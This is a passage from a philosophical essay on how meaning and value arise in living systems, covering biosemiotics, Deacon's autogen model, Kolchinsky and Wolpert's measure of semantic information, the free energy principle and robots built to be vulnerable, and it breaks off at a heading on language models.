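He is more convincing about relations. A mutation that changed only the ball or only the socket of the shoulder joint would cripple an animal, but one that changed both might do no harm. The fit between the two bones therefore helps explain which shoulders exist. This counts against Maturana and Varela's view that such relations belong only to the observer's description. The fit between a bacterium and sugar can help explain things in the same way.

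In August 2008, Hoffmeyer, the Estonian biologist Kalevi Kull and several others met at Saka, on the Baltic coast, to agree on a foundation for their field. Their first thesis was that all living things, and only living things, use signs. *Discussion of the Conceptual Basis of Biosemiotics* (Robinson, Southgate and Deacon, 2010) reviews the group's conditions for semiosis, the activity of signs, which include agency, being part of a process directed at an end, and the possibility of error. These conditions are sensible, but anyone who accepts them cannot use signs to explain agency or purpose, because a process must already have both to count as semiosis.

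### Barbieri's codes

The Italian biologist Marcello Barbieri agreed that cells produce meaning but denied that they interpret anything. Zhou (2025) sets out Barbieri's view in *Biosemiotics, code biology, and operational interpretation*. For Barbieri, a code is a set of rules that connect two independent kinds of object through adaptors, and the rules could have been different. In a cell, groups of three RNA letters, called codons, determine the order of the amino acids in a protein. Transfer RNA is the adaptor. It pairs with a codon at one end and carries the corresponding amino acid at the other, and no direct chemical attraction links the codon to the amino acid.

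An experiment that François Chapeville and his colleagues published in 1962 shows how mechanical this is. They took transfer RNA carrying the amino acid cysteine and chemically turned the cysteine into alanine while it was still attached. The cell's protein-building machinery then put alanine where the code specifies cysteine. Nothing checks the amino acid at that stage, so the link between codon and amino acid depends entirely on the transfer RNA. The code also varies in nature, with the codon CUG standing for leucine in most organisms but usually for serine in some yeasts of the genus *Candida*.

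Barbieri thought that interpretation means choosing between possible meanings according to context, and that this takes memory and a brain. Protein synthesis allows no such choice. He also thought that biosemioticians put themselves outside modern science by rejecting mechanistic explanation. At the end of 2012 he resigned as editor-in-chief of the journal *Biosemiotics* and, with eleven colleagues, founded a separate field called code biology.

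A code in Barbieri's sense is easy to identify without speaking of value. *Molecular Codes in Biological and Chemical Reaction Networks* describes algorithms that search a reaction network for such codes. The paper applies them to gene translation, combustion, and the chemistry of the Martian atmosphere, so using them does not require deciding beforehand whether anything in the network is alive.

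But we also want to call the alanine in Chapeville's experiment the wrong amino acid, even though the chemistry ran as usual. Zhou objects that Barbieri does not explain where this standard of correctness comes from. Barbieri attributes organic codes to a "codemaker", the organic system itself. Zhou argues that if the codemaker is only a mechanism, the explanation presupposes the standard, and if it gives meaning to the code, it interprets after all. A follower of Millikan could say that cysteine is correct because cells that put it in that position left more descendants. Barbieri can't easily use this answer, because he distinguishes natural conventions such as the genetic code from the results of natural selection.

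### Which comes first

If a sign needs an interpreter, and an interpreter is whatever uses signs, we can't explain either one by the other. Terrence Deacon, an anthropologist at Berkeley who had taken part in the Saka meeting, holds that nothing in an object makes it a sign. A thermometer indicates the temperature to one person and reminds another of a drinking straw. Peirce makes the difficulty worse by treating the interpretant as a further sign. Zhou doesn't consider this a vicious circle, since it leads us to ask what kind of system can make something a sign. That is the right question, but the answer must describe the system without mentioning signs.

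The Finnish philosopher Tommi Vehkavaara gave an answer of this sort in 2003. He thought Peirce and Uexküll had both assumed a more complex agent than they needed. Like Bickhard, he started from things that last only while something keeps them out of equilibrium. He credited these things with a minimal natural self-interest in whatever keeps them that way.

According to Vehkavaara, the simplest kind of representation occurs in systems that can switch between two or more ways of maintaining themselves, because such a system can switch at the wrong moment. This representation is a precursor to signs and does not yet have an object. Objects appear only when a system keeps updating its picture of the situation and can detect what stays the same from one update to the next. On his account, only a system like this has an Umwelt and signs with Peirce's three terms.

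This breaks the circle, because something can be good for a system before anything means anything to it. The tick needs blood whether or not the smell of butyric acid stands for blood. Enactive theorists also put value before signs, but they start from a network of processes that produces an identity, and Weber and Varela also attribute a point of view to it. Vehkavaara assumes less, so he has to grant that even a candle flame has a self-interest.

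He can do so because his "self-interest" implies no point of view. But then the word means little more than that the flame depends on certain conditions. If we replaced "self-interest" with "dependence" throughout, we could still describe how a system comes to switch between two ways of maintaining itself, but we would lose the reason for calling one switch right and another wrong. Vehkavaara has therefore shown how signs could arise from value without circularity, but he derives value itself from self-maintenance by much the same step as Bickhard.

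Emmeche, one of Hoffmeyer's collaborators, suggested in 1994 that chemical signs could exist outside any autonomous, self-reproducing system. *The Informational Substrate of Chemical Evolution* calls this very problematic, on the grounds that a system can refer to itself only if its organisation is closed. Vehkavaara would probably agree that some kind of self-maintenance must exist before signs can, though he would require less of it.

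### Deacon's imaginary virus

Deacon has tried since 2006 to describe the simplest system that could interpret anything. Deacon (2015), in *Steps to a science of biosemiotics*, opens with Barbieri's charge that biosemiotics can't be reconciled with science, and his own model uses nothing but ordinary chemistry. An ordinary virus is a shell around some genetic material, and it needs a host cell to copy both. Deacon imagines a virus that has no genes and needs no host, which he calls an autogen. Nobody has made one, but he thinks a chemist could. His fullest account, from 2021, begins like this:

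1. Two catalysts produce each other. The first turns one raw material into the second catalyst, and the second turns another raw material into the first. Both multiply while the raw materials last, but they also drift apart, and *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality* explains that the process stops growing once production no longer outpaces the drift.
2. One of these reactions also yields a by-product whose molecules fit together into a closed shell, as the shell proteins of viruses do. A shell forms only where there are many such molecules, which is where the catalysts are at work, so it tends to enclose some of them.
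3. Inside the closed shell the raw materials run out and all activity stops. The autogen can remain in this state until something breaks it.
4. If it breaks where there are raw materials, the catalysts start again and produce more catalysts and more shell. A new shell closes around them, and sometimes two shells do.

The shell keeps the catalysts together, and the catalysts supply the shell. This is a very simple case of the mutual dependence that the organisational account relies on, and a chemist can describe all of it without value terms.

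Deacon claims that interpretation begins at the fourth step. The damage is a sign of what is not the autogen, and the rebuilding is the interpretant, since it restores the boundary between the autogen and everything else. The autogen responds to every kind of damage in the same way, so it does not distinguish between them. Deacon therefore classes the damage as the most basic kind of sign, Peirce's icon, which stands for its object through likeness.

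He then changes the shell so that molecules of raw material can stick to its surface, and the shell weakens as more of them stick. Such a shell tends to break where the autogen can rebuild itself. Suppose half of all places are rich in raw materials, an autogen that breaks in a rich place becomes two, and one that breaks in a poor place is lost. If shells break equally often in both, 50 of every 100 broken autogens are lost and the other 50 become 100, so the population stays the same size. If they break three times as often in rich places, 75 of the 100 break there and become 150. Selection would soon spread the modified shell. Deacon calls its weakening an index, a sign that stands for its object through a physical connection, and takes it to be about how well the surroundings suit the autogen.

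Larger autogens would have a further problem, since *n* kinds of molecule form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs (6 for 4 kinds, 190 for 20), and most of the reactions between them would be useless or harmful. Deacon supposes that autogens came to produce nucleotides, the building blocks of RNA, as carriers of energy and stored them safely by linking them into chains. Catalysts would stick to different parts of a chain according to their shapes, and those that sat close together would react more often. Chains that brought useful partners together would leave more copies, until the order of nucleotides matched the pattern of useful reactions. Deacon thinks this is how a molecule can come to be about other molecules. He grants that this stage is more speculative and does not explain the genetic code.

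### What a weak shell is about

At the fourth step, Deacon goes beyond what the chemistry supports by supplying the "about" himself. When the shell breaks, the catalysts meet raw materials and react with them, as they would if somebody had poured them out of a bottle. The rebuilding may fail, but that failure would not be a false statement about the damage, because nothing in the autogen stands for the damage apart from the damage itself. For the same reason, nothing in the autogen could signal damage that had not happened.

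The sensitive shell has a better claim. The number of molecules on its surface can fail to match the supply of raw materials around it. If a useless molecule had the right shape to stick to the shell and weaken it, the autogen would break open where raw materials are scarce and be lost, much as a bacterium wastes its energy on saccharin. The shell can weaken in the wrong conditions whether or not anyone observes it.

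Correlation and mismatch are still not enough. Some pills have a coating that resists stomach acid and dissolves in the intestine, where the drug should act. In an unusual stomach the coating may dissolve too early, but if it is about the intestine at all, it is so only for the people who designed it. The autogen is different because its breaking open leads to more shells of the same kind. This could matter because of the past, since sensitive shells exist today because earlier ones broke open in rich places. In that case Deacon's account is Millikan's theory with a very simple example. Or it could matter because breaking open helps this autogen now, and then the first sensitive shell would already have interpreted its surroundings, even if it arose by accident.

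Deacon leans towards the second view. He holds that the weakening can be about the value of the surroundings only because the autogen can already rebuild itself. Zhou reports that in 2024 Miguel García-Valdecasas and Deacon also argued against explaining functions by selection, because they see selection as a statistical change in populations that does no physical work. That is true of selection, but Millikan needs only the fact that earlier shells did something that explains why similar shells exist now.

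So a sensitive shell can fail to match its surroundings even if no one notices, which partly justifies the word "about", but only if we also grant that rebuilding is a success and dispersal a failure. Deacon says the autogen is disposed to rebuild itself and may fail to do so. A marble in a bowl is likewise disposed to roll to the bottom and may get stuck, yet we don't think it has failed at anything.

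### Critics of the autogen

Andrew Robinson and Christopher Southgate, of the University of Exeter, raised some of these doubts with Deacon in a 2010 conversation, when he still called the autogen an autocell. They accepted that a simple autocell generates form, but argued that it interprets something only if it responds to its surroundings and selection has favoured that response. Under those conditions, they thought that even a single RNA molecule that switches between two shapes could count as interpreting.

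Deacon replied that in the simplest autocell the use of signs has not yet separated from function. He called this first stage "UR-semiosis" and placed it in a grey area between chemistry and life. He is probably right that the change was gradual, but fins also changed gradually into legs, and that is no reason to call the earliest fins legs. He still has to explain why this first stage already counts as semiosis.

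In the same exchange, Robinson and Southgate observed that an autocell with a sensitive shell doesn't preserve itself, since it falls apart and new autocells form from the pieces. Deacon answered that they had identified the individual with one collection of molecules, whereas the Saka group regarded the whole lineage as an extended individual. This explains why falling apart could count as success, but the success then belongs to the lineage rather than to the single autocell. A similar shift occurred when defenders of the organisational account treated parent and offspring as one system.

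Froese (2021), in *To understand the origin of life we must first understand the role of normativity*, argues that Deacon's model tacitly assumes that a living thing could be inert as long as nothing outside disturbed it, and that life could have begun with a single self-contained individual. He rejects both assumptions as "passive individualism". His case against the first is strong, because a closed autogen needs no upkeep. It is therefore not precarious in the enactive sense, and until it breaks, nothing depends on what it does. Deacon could point to bacterial spores, which lie dormant for years with hardly any metabolism and which most biologists still count as alive. But each spore was made by an active cell, while Deacon's model has the inert form from the beginning.

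In *Data and context*, Dickins doubts that Deacon has a problem to solve. Deacon had complained that biologists reduce information to the copying of patterns, which provides no standard of error because some sequences simply get copied and others don't. Dickins answers that, as far as he knows, nobody bases a theory of biological information on copying alone. He treats information as data plus context, and prefers to call a codon a piece of data, which is not about anything. The codon determines which amino acid comes next, and if all 20 were equally likely, that would remove log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, of uncertainty. It can do this only in a context that is ready to respond, and evolution explains how such contexts arose.

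Dickins is right that biologists such as Richard Dawkins never supposed that genes do anything outside a developing organism. But a thermostat also responds to data in a context, and a wrong reading is an error only for the thermostat's owner. Dickins's formula does not explain why a wrong amino acid should be an error for the cell. He can appeal to evolution, but then he and Millikan have the same thing left to explain.

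Zhou sides with Deacon and hopes to win over Barbieri too. He argues that the simple autogen meets all of Peirce's conditions, with the autogen as the object, its dynamic structure as the sign and the rebuilt autogen as the interpretant. He calls this "operational interpretation" and stresses that it is fully mechanistic and needs no mind. He expects Barbieri to reply that he has merely redefined the word. That reply would have some force, because the sign in Zhou's scheme is the structure of the object it stands for, and it is hard to see how such a sign could misrepresent its object. The Saka group made the possibility of misrepresentation a condition of semiosis.

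### Feeling as the interpretant

Other writers have tried to join biosemiotics to the enactive approach. In the year of his joint paper with Varela, Andreas Weber proposed a link through Jonas and the American philosopher Susanne Langer. In *Feeling the signs*, Weber (2002) explains that Jonas criticized the cyberneticists for describing an animal as perception and movement joined by feedback, and leaving out feeling. Weber identifies feeling, the missing third term, with Peirce's interpretant. On this view, when an animal smells smoke, is afraid and runs, its fear makes the smoke a sign of danger.

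This has the merit of building value into the sign, because the smoke means danger to an animal that has something to fear. But it requires Weber to say either that bacteria feel or that they don't interpret anything. He accepts that even basic forms of life may have a subjective perspective, but he bases this on Jonas's step from need to concern, which has the same gap as before.

Langer was more careful about how far feeling extends, and criticised Jonas for believing that it accompanies every process in an organism. She thought of feeling as a phase that some bodily processes go through, and compared it to the red glow of heated metal, which is just a state of the metal. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks feeling is something added to the bodily process. However, iron glows visibly only above roughly 500 degrees Celsius, and physicists can explain why. Nobody has found a similar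 threshold for feeling, so we cannot use the comparison to decide whether a tick feels anything.

Paulo De Jesus thought that enactive theorists should not have begun with feeling. In 2016 he argued that by relying on phenomenology, the study of experience from within, they had modelled all life on human experience. This was hard to reconcile with their own claim that mind develops continuously from the simplest life. He proposed a "biosemiotic enactivism", which keeps the enactive idea that organisms bring about their own worlds but explains it through signs. In *Enacting Enaction-Enaction Enacted*, De Jesus (2022) extends the criticism, arguing that enactive theorists often reproduce the anthropocentrism they reject.

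The charge is fair to Jonas and to Weber and Varela, who asked us to recognise in a bacterium our own wish to live. It applies less to Di Paolo, whose definition of adaptivity refers only to a system's states and the limits of its viability. Signs also carry human associations, since Peirce's best-known definition mentions a person, and Hoffmeyer's example of smoke persuades us partly because we know what fear is like. Signs do have one advantage over feelings, because a biologist can observe a stimulus, a response and the conditions that usually go with them. But the simple autogen shows how easily we can assign these roles to a process that involves no meaning.

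*Codepoietic Generation of Meaningful Information in the Evolving Biosphere* (2025) combines the two traditions without appealing to experience. It treats autopoiesis as the basic organisation of a living thing and adds Uexküll's functional circle to explain how living things adapt flexibly to changing conditions. This is close to Di Paolo's correction of Weber and Varela, with the functional circle in place of adaptivity. It also drops the part of Uexküll's theory most open to De Jesus's charge. Uexküll had heard of ticks in Rostock that had survived 18 years without food. He wondered how a tick could bear to wait so long, and concluded that time must stand still for her until the smell arrives. If we describe only the functional circle, we can say that nothing triggered it for 18 years and leave open whether the tick experienced anything while it waited.

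## Measuring what matters to a system, from 2018 to the present

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) proposed a way to measure how much of the information a system carries about its surroundings helps it survive. For example, a tick waiting on a twig warms up in the sun and sways in the wind, so the state of its body carries information about the weather as well as about passing mammals, but only a small part of that information helps it stay alive. If the method works, scientists could establish how much a piece of information matters to a system without first asking what it means to the system.

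### Scrambling what a system knows

Claude Shannon's 1948 theory treats information as correlation, like that between a tree's rings and its age. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Shannon deliberately left meaning aside. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call information in his sense syntactic, and they define semantic information as the part of a system's syntactic information about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to go on existing.

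Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted a measure of semantic information that depends only on how a system and its environment behave. Economists judge information by how much it helps someone reach a goal such as profit, but someone outside the system has to supply that goal. Teleosemantics takes the goal from natural selection, which excludes protocells, synthetic organisms and anything else that selection did not shape. Under their definition, a frog created by lightning could have semantic information about the first fly it saw, even though selection did not shape the frog.

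To find out whether information is necessary, they ask what would happen without it. For example, many birds might hide food in their forests and remember where. If we then move each bird to another bird's forest, the birds have the same memories and the forests contain as much food, but the memories no longer match the hiding places. More birds will starve within the year, so the match was helping to keep them alive. If we move rocks between fields in the same way, no more of them will crumble in a year. An hour after we move hurricanes to other patches of warm sea, they will also be much as they would have been if we had left them in place.

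This lets us state a difference between a hurricane and a bird without value terms. Both need a supply of energy, but the bird's state must also match where the energy is.

### One bit of knowledge and six bits of viability

To put a number on the difference, Kolchinsky and Wolpert need a measure of how well a system is persisting. Enactive theorists picture viability as a region of states. Kolchinsky and Wolpert instead use entropy, which measures how widely a system's probable states are spread. If p(x) is the probability of state x, the entropy is

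S = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

It is zero if the system is certain to be in one state, and log₂ n if it could equally well be in any of n states. They define viability at a chosen time τ as negative entropy:

V(τ) = −S(τ).

Their reason is that there are far more ways of being dead than of being alive. By one estimate they cite, the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium outnumber the living ones by a factor of about 2^46,000,000. A bacterium whose probable states are spread over many of these arrangements is almost certainly dead. The value of the information is then the viability that the system loses when we scramble it:

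ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled) = S(scrambled) − S(actual).

Suppose food lies at one of two sites with equal chance, and a forager has time to visit only one. An informed forager goes to the right site and survives. A scrambled forager is equally likely to go to either site, so it survives half the time. Let "alive" be a single state and "dead" be 1,024 equally likely states. The informed forager is always in the living state, so its entropy is 0 bits. The scrambled forager has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it is alive and, in the half of cases in which it is dead, 10 more bits about which dead state it is in, since log₂ 1,024 = 10. Its entropy is 1 + ½ × 10 = 6 bits. One bit of information about the food therefore adds 6 bits of viability, measured as lower entropy.

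The forager might also have a second bit of information, about whether the sky is blue or grey. If we scramble only this bit, the forager still finds the food, so the bit doesn't affect its viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert calculate the amount of semantic information by scrambling as much as they can without changing the system's viability, then measuring what is left, which here is 1 bit out of 2. In their own version, the forager has 1,000 useless bits and still only 1 that matters.

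They also simulated a forager in the middle of a row of five sites. Food lay at one of the five with equal chance, and the forager started with exact information about its location, which amounts to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. But the forager could eat from its own site and the ones on either side, so it only had to distinguish the left end, the right end and the middle three. These have probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, which gives about 1.37 bits of semantic information. After five steps, the information had raised the forager's viability by about 22.1 bits, in a model where death added 100 bits of entropy.

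Information can take far less energy to acquire than it helps a system gain. Acquiring one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If the bit reveals which of two places has a hamburger containing a million joules, a system without it would miss half a million joules on average.

A second simulated forager moved away from food instead of towards it. Its information had a value of about −13.7 bits, because a forager with scrambled information would have reached the food more often. Kolchinsky and Wolpert think such negative values show how semantic information can misrepresent the world. This does not seem right, since the second forager had perfectly accurate information about where the food was but acted on it badly.

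Their definition of content has a related problem. They define the content of a system's state as the probability of each environmental state given the system's state, after removing correlations that don't help the system survive. Suppose that when a bacterium's receptor is active, the bacterium is near sugar nine times out of ten and near saccharin the tenth time. The content of the active state is then "sugar with probability 0.9, saccharin with probability 0.1". A bacterium near saccharin is not mistaken, because the content already includes saccharin. So the method measures how much a correlation contributes to survival, but it does not explain how a state could be false.

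### What the analyst still chooses

The result of 6 bits depended on several choices, which we can vary one at a time.

| Choice | Entropy if informed | Entropy if scrambled | Value of the first bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| "Dead" counts as 4 states | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| "Dead" counts as 1 state | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Time span too short for anyone to starve | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Time span in which every forager dies | 10 | 10 | 0 |

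Changing the number of dead states does not change the forager. A physicist could object that the arrangements of the forager's atoms determine the correct number, but nobody can count these for a real animal. The method also requires many dead states. If "dead" were a single state and every forager died, the entropy would be 0 bits, so certain death would have the same viability as certain survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that low entropy does not guarantee that a system is still itself, noting that a rhinoceros and a human being both have it.

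The last two rows concern time. Every forager dies eventually, so over a long enough span no information has any value. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that for humans the span should be between about 100 milliseconds, the fastest reaction time, and 100 years. This is sensible, but following it requires already knowing roughly how long humans live. The choice of span can even make the value negative. For example, a salmon's ability to find its home river has a negative value over the months of its last journey, regardless of how it affects the fish's descendants.

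The analyst also draws the boundary between system and environment. If we draw it around the forager and both sites together, the match between forager and food is inside the system, which leaves nothing to scramble between the system and its surroundings. The result also depends on the range of circumstances considered. The hurricanes lost nothing because scrambling moved them from one patch of warm sea to another. If the range had included cold water and dry land, scrambling would have put some hurricanes over land, where they would have weakened. The same measure would then have counted their being over warm water as valuable information.

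Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe the viability function as "exogenously determined by the scientist", and list the boundary, time span and starting conditions as further choices. But they think viability differs from an ordinary goal because any physical system can have it and almost any other goal requires the system to keep existing. They also propose making the other choices objectively, by searching for the boundaries, time spans and starting conditions that maximize the value or amount of semantic information. Such a search might identify organisms in a simulated world without anyone specifying them beforehand.

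That would be real progress on the test of identification. On ownership, the method does about as well as the enactive account and leaves the same gap. It is a fact about the forager that it would die without the information, but the analyst still decides to count dying as a loss.

### Foragers with faulty sensors

In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (2023), Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues tested the method on a more realistic forager. It moves at a constant speed across a square field, burning fuel from a tank, and dies when the tank is empty. About 1,000 pieces of food lie scattered at random, and old pieces decay while new ones appear. Each piece refills a tenth of the tank. The forager picks up food within 1 unit and detects it up to 4 units away. When it detects a piece, it turns towards the food and keeps going until it has eaten.

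Sowinski and colleagues scrambled the forager's information by making it turn in slightly the wrong direction. They set the noise η between 0, for a perfect sensor, and 1, for a random direction. At noise η, the error could be anything up to 180η degrees to either side. The information the forager gets from detecting a piece of food is

T = log₂(1/η),

which is 0 bits for a random direction and grows without limit as the sensor approaches perfection. They tested 200 levels of noise and ran 10,000 simulations at each, starting the forager with half a tank. They used its average lifetime as its viability instead of negative entropy.

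Small errors made almost no difference to the forager's lifetime, but noise above a certain level shortened it sharply. Sowinski and colleagues call this level the semantic threshold, and we can find it with geometry. A forager with pick-up radius r that heads for food at distance R will still reach it if its direction is off by no more than the angle whose sine is r/R. With r = 1 and R = 4, that angle is about 14.5 degrees, which corresponds to a noise of about 0.08, or 3.6 bits. More precise information hardly helps the forager, because it will pick up the food anyway.

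Sowinski and colleagues tried six speeds and four ways of searching when no food was in range, including a random walk and an irregular pattern of short and long flights like those of some animals. These changed how long the forager lived but not the threshold. Even a forager with a useless sensor found some food by accident. At one of these speeds, their formula gives it an average life of 0.83 of the time a full tank lasts, compared with 0.5 if it had eaten nothing.

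The threshold is a good measure of how much information is enough, but it differs slightly from Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition. They required that scrambling leave viability unchanged, and even a small error makes the forager travel slightly further to its food. By that standard, every bit counts as semantic. Sowinski and colleagues use a looser standard, marking the point at which the forager begins to miss food. A toy car that collected bottle caps with the same pick-up and detection radii would begin to miss them at the same point. The threshold matters to the forager because missing food shortens its life, and the geometry does not include that effect.

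Sowinski and colleagues write that viability in their model is "endogenously defined", whereas Kolchinsky and Wolpert had said the opposite about their own. Both descriptions are partly right. The lifetime of the forager in Sowinski and colleagues' model follows from its speed, its fuel and the supply of food, without anyone assigning it a score. But Sowinski and colleagues chose lifetime as the measure of viability, and they programmed the forager to stop when its fuel reaches zero.

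Others have since applied the theory more widely. *Exo-Daisy World* (2024) applies it to a version of Daisyworld, an imaginary planet whose daisies help regulate its temperature. *The Physics of Life* (2025) proposes an experiment in a flow reactor, a vessel through which chemicals pass continuously. Such an experiment would be valuable because in the simulations so far, a programmer has set the conditions of survival.

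### Synthetic cells that work for a doctor

Synthetic cells might seem the obvious place to look for survival conditions that nobody programmed. They are tiny compartments that biologists fill with molecules to make them behave in some ways like living cells. *Synthetic Cells Extract Semantic Information From Their Environment* (Ruzzante, Del Moro and Magarini, 2023) simulates synthetic cells among cancer cells. The cancer cells release a signal molecule, and when it reaches a synthetic cell, that cell produces a drug that kills the cancer cells. The information of interest is the correlation between the cancer cells and the chemistry inside the synthetic cell.

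*A Role for Bottom-Up Synthetic Cells in the Internet of Bio-Nano Things?* explains that nobody has yet built a living synthetic cell, so researchers adapt the method by measuring whether the cell completes a predefined task. Lekić, Zoofaghari and colleagues (2025) do this explicitly in a model of drug delivery. Their viability function is the treatment's performance, which they calculate from the relation between a drug's dose and its effect. They define semantic information as the information the system needs to achieve its therapeutic goal.

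The goal of killing cancer cells belongs to the doctor and the patient. The synthetic cell gains nothing by it, and if the designers had made it respond to healthy cells, it would poison those just as readily. These studies may well lead to better medicine, but by replacing survival with a task, they bring back a goal set from outside, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted to avoid.

*Chemical Systems for Wetware Artificial Life* distinguishes machine-like synthetic cells from organism-like ones. In a machine-like cell, signals have meaning for the designer, who decided in advance what the cell should respond to. An organism-like cell would produce itself, and signals would acquire meaning through how they affected its upkeep. Nobody has built an organism-like cell, although the paper suggests that present synthetic cells may have some organism-like traits, since molecules can interact in ways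 the designers did not plan.

### Preferences as expectations

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has tried to derive a system's goals from the fact that it persists. In 1994 he worked with Edelman on a simulation of value systems in the brain, but his later theory, the free energy principle, has no separate value signal. It starts from the observation that a living thing spends its time in a small number of the states it could be in. For a fish, being in water is very probable and lying on a beach is very improbable. Improbable states are surprising in the technical sense, and a fish that stays alive avoids them.

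The surprise of an observation o is −log₂ p(o), where p(o) is the probability that the system's model assigns to it. A system cannot usually calculate this directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of the observation. But it can work with a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise, which Friston calls free energy:

F = D − log₂ p(o).

D, which is never negative, measures how far the system's estimate of the causes is from the best estimate its model allows. The system can reduce D by improving its estimate, which is perception. It can also act so that its observations are probable under its model.

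In this framework, to want something is to expect it. Suppose a simulated forager expects to be fed with probability 0.9 and hungry with probability 0.1. Being fed then has a surprise of 0.15 bits, and being hungry one of 3.32 bits. A path to the left leads to food 80 per cent of the time, and a path to the right 30 per cent of the time. The average surprise is

- left: 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 3.32 ≈ 0.79 bits
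- right: 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 3.32 ≈ 2.37 bits

so the forager goes left. The models that Friston and others use also favour actions that reduce uncertainty, but preferences enter them in much this way, as expectations that the agent has before it acts.

This answers the natural objection that if living things avoid surprise, they should all find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark discussed this objection in 2012. They replied that creatures like us expect light, food and company, so a dark room would soon become very surprising.

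But if we swap the two numbers, so that the forager expects to be hungry with probability 0.9, it takes the right-hand path and usually starves, while minimising its surprise as well as before. That probability was in the model before the forager acted, and it determines what counts as success. This looks like a priori semantics again, with an expectation in place of Edelman's value signal. Where a modeller writes the probability into a program, that objection seems correct to me, because the number is the modeller's preference.

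Defenders of the free energy principle can reply that in a real animal nobody writes the number. A fish's expectation is a description of the whole fish, including the gills and fins that suit it to life in water, rather than a separate part with a meaning given in advance. A fish could not have gills and "expect" dry land. On this reading, the look-up table that Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher object to does not exist.

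The reply avoids their charge but makes the expectations too weak to serve as values. What usually happens to an animal isn't always good for it. Someone whose back has hurt every day for 20 years is in a highly probable state when it hurts, yet the pain is still bad for him. The defender could say the relevant probabilities are those of humans in general, or of the ancestors who survived to have children. But then the standard comes from the species or its history, and Millikan has already explained how a standard could come from there.

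Another reply is that an agent can learn its preferences from experience. This makes the agent more flexible, as learning did for value systems. But an agent that comes to prefer whatever it encounters often could learn to prefer falling into a hole, and we would again need some other standard to call that a mistake.

The description also applies very widely. In 2020 Manuel Baltieri, Christopher Buckley and Jelle Bruineberg showed that it fits the governor of a steam engine, a pair of spinning weights that closes a valve when the engine runs too fast. One can write equations in which the governor "expects" the speed that the mill owner wanted and acts to bring it about. Baltieri and his colleagues concluded that such a model may be only an observer's implicit description of the system.

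### Steady states and changing bodies

Friston and others have claimed that the free energy principle accounts for autopoiesis, and some of his colleagues have written that it absorbs the enactive approach. In *Laying down a forking path*, Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022) argue that these claims rest on misreadings.

In one reconstruction, Friston's 2013 argument starts with a system that changes partly at random but eventually settles down, so that the probability of each state no longer changes. He then assumes that a Markov blanket separates the inside of the system from the outside. The blanket is a set of variables through which all influence between inside and outside passes, so once we know the values of these variables, learning about the inside gives us no further information about the outside. He concludes that such a system "will appear to actively maintain its structural and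 dynamical integrity", and connects this with autopoiesis.

Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer object that a Markov blanket isn't a membrane, because a cell makes its own membrane, whereas a Markov blanket is a pattern of statistical dependence. If everything that passes between a room and the street passes through one window, the state of the window could serve as a blanket for the room, but the room did not make the window. They also trace an ambiguity in Friston's talk of how systems "appear" back to Ashby. In 1962 Ashby proposed taking a large system that had settled down, dividing it in two, and calling one part "organism" and the other "environment". The "organism" would seem remarkably good at surviving. It is unclear whether he meant that organisms really are distinct from their surroundings or that an observer draws the line.

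Their other main objection is that a theory which assumes fixed probabilities cannot describe how living things change through their history. The probabilities of a system's states stay the same once it has settled down, but living things change which states they can settle into. A child who learns to swim acquires new ways of being affected by water, and of doing well or badly in it, rather than merely moving to a less frequent state of the system she already was. In the enactive account, an agent can change the rules of its own interaction with the world, including which variables matter.

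A defender could answer that the probabilities need to be fixed only for a while. The child would be in one steady state this summer and another next summer, and learning would be the slow change between them. This may work mathematically, but the theory would then describe only how a system keeps to its current expectations. Something else would have to explain why it comes to have new ones worth keeping to.

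Julian Kiverstein, Michael Kirchhoff and Tom Froese argued in 2022 that it was too early to call the free energy principle and the enactive approach incompatible. They think the principle needs the enactive account of where meaning comes from, and that enactive theorists need the principle's mathematics to describe autonomy precisely. This is a modest defence, since it concedes that the principle does not explain meaning by itself. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer are also modest in that they claim no proof of impossibility and accept that models based on the principle can be useful for analysing data.

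### Machines that have to look after themselves

In 2009 Froese and Tom Ziemke set out two conditions that, on the enactive account, an artificial system must meet for things to matter to it. It must generate its own identity at some level of description, and it must be adaptive in Di Paolo's sense. They thought robots of the time failed the first condition, because a robot's body remains in one piece whatever the robot does.

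Engineers have found the second condition much easier. In a learning method that Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin described in 2014, an agent has internal variables, such as temperature, and a target for each. The agent is rewarded for an action by how much closer it brings these variables to their targets. If the target is 37 degrees, an agent that cools from 39 to 38 earns a reward of 1. This is more flexible than a fixed reward, because warming up is rewarded when the agent is too cold and penalized when it is too hot. But a programmer chose the target, and a simulated agent at 45 degrees suffers no damage unless the programmer adds some.

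Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed in 2019 that robots should be vulnerable. They recommended soft materials that can tear, with sensors throughout, so that a robot would have to protect itself. In 2022 Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven tried a version of the idea in software. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, and its responses to the digits affected its own ability to learn. When the researchers kept changing which label went with which digit, this network adapted better than an ordinary one, especially when the changes were fast.

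The result suggests that having something to lose can be useful, but it does not show that the network had anything to lose in the sense that interests Jonas. Its learning could deteriorate, but a car's brakes can also deteriorate without the car having anything at stake. The EcoBot robots, built in Bristol, are a little closer to organisms because they get their electricity from bacteria that digest food such as dead flies. However, they use the food only for energy, not to rebuild their parts. A machine that had to find the material for its own repair, and fell apart if it didn't, would have a much better claim to having something to lose.

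### Whether a language model has anything at stake

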